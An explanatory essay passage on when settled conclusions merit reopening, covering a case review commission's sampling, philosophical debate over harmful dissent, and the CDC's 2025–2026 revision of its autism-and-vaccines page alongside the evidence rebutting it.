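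In 2026 inspectors examined 60 of the Commission's cases and found that the staff had reached a sound conclusion in all of them. That is reassuring, but a sample of 60 can easily miss rare errors. If the error rate were 5%, around 70 of the year's decisions not to refer would be wrong, yet even a representative sample of 60 cases would contain no errors about 5% of the time.

This costs about £10.6 million a year. A detailed review takes 46 weeks on average, and in March 2026, 101 cases had been open for at least two years. About 41% of applicants had not yet used their normal right of appeal, so the Commission could rarely refer their cases but still had to check each one.

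### Reopening without new evidence

Some people press to reopen a question without offering new evidence or arguments. Philosophers of science disagree about whether this can do enough harm to justify treating it differently from other dissent.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015) that some dissent slows science down. Climate researchers have had to spend time answering poor objections, and personal attacks can make them avoid certain topics or understate their results. Biddle and Leuschner consider dissent from a hypothesis harmful if four conditions hold:

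- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It protects producers, such as oil companies, from risk at the public's expense.
- The producers and the people at risk are largely different groups.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no set of criteria reliably separates harmful from useful dissent. Scientists often disagree about which standards apply, and people disagree about which risks are acceptable, so a rule against harmful dissent could also silence legitimate critics. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think it is better to make scientific institutions more trustworthy and openly debate the values behind a policy.

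The four conditions don't clearly cover the vaccine dispute. People who blame vaccines for autism usually present themselves as protecting the public from producers, so the third condition doesn't clearly apply, however weak their research is. The expected-value rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whose interests a claim serves. If nothing has changed since the last careful check, the chance of overturning the verdict is no higher than before, and a system can decline to investigate further while keeping the claim on file.

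In its web page *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that studies had found no links between any vaccine ingredients and autism. The agency replaced the page on 19 November 2025, under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines. In the new version, the CDC argues that the evidence doesn't justify saying that vaccines don't cause autism, because no research has excluded the possibility that infant vaccines cause it.

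The agency cites official reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It also argues that no study has ruled out a link with any of the other vaccines recommended in a child's first year. It accepts that reviews found strong evidence against a link with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, but objects that this evidence comes only from observational studies. Finally, it points to a correlation between the rise in autism and the amount of aluminum in vaccines, and to a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one part of a large Danish study.

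*Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, from FactCheck.org, collects replies to the CDC's claims. Researchers have not tested every vaccine separately, but they have tested the specific explanations people proposed, including the MMR vaccine, a mercury-based preservative, aluminum, and the number of vaccines given, and none held up. A randomized trial of the MMR vaccine would be unethical because it would leave some children unprotected. The Danish study of more than 1.2 million children found no association between aluminum in vaccines and autism. The result the CDC cites is one of over 540 secondary comparisons in that study. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of those would be statistically significant even if aluminum had no effect.

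Anders Hviid, one of the Danish researchers, called the new page "a reversal of the burden of proof". The agency is right that the evidence is thinner for some vaccines than for MMR. But studies can never completely rule out a small effect, so requiring them to would keep every question open. A World Health Organization panel that drew on 31 studies again found no causal link, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*.

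*The science wasn’t settled. The CDC finally admitted it*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the change. It points out that the CDC has data on American children's exposure to aluminum in vaccines but has never analyzed them for effects on brain development. If the records are suitable, that analysis could be fairly cheap and might be worth running. That would justify pursuing the question, but not withdrawing the verdict before the results are in.

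In July 2026 the agency altered the page again but kept its main claim, as Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*. The next month President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for the rise in autism. By then Kennedy's research effort had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link after more than a year, according to Seitz and Armour (2026) in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*. The government had begun to act on a reversal, and to risk more cases of preventable disease, before its own inquiry had produced any evidence to support one.
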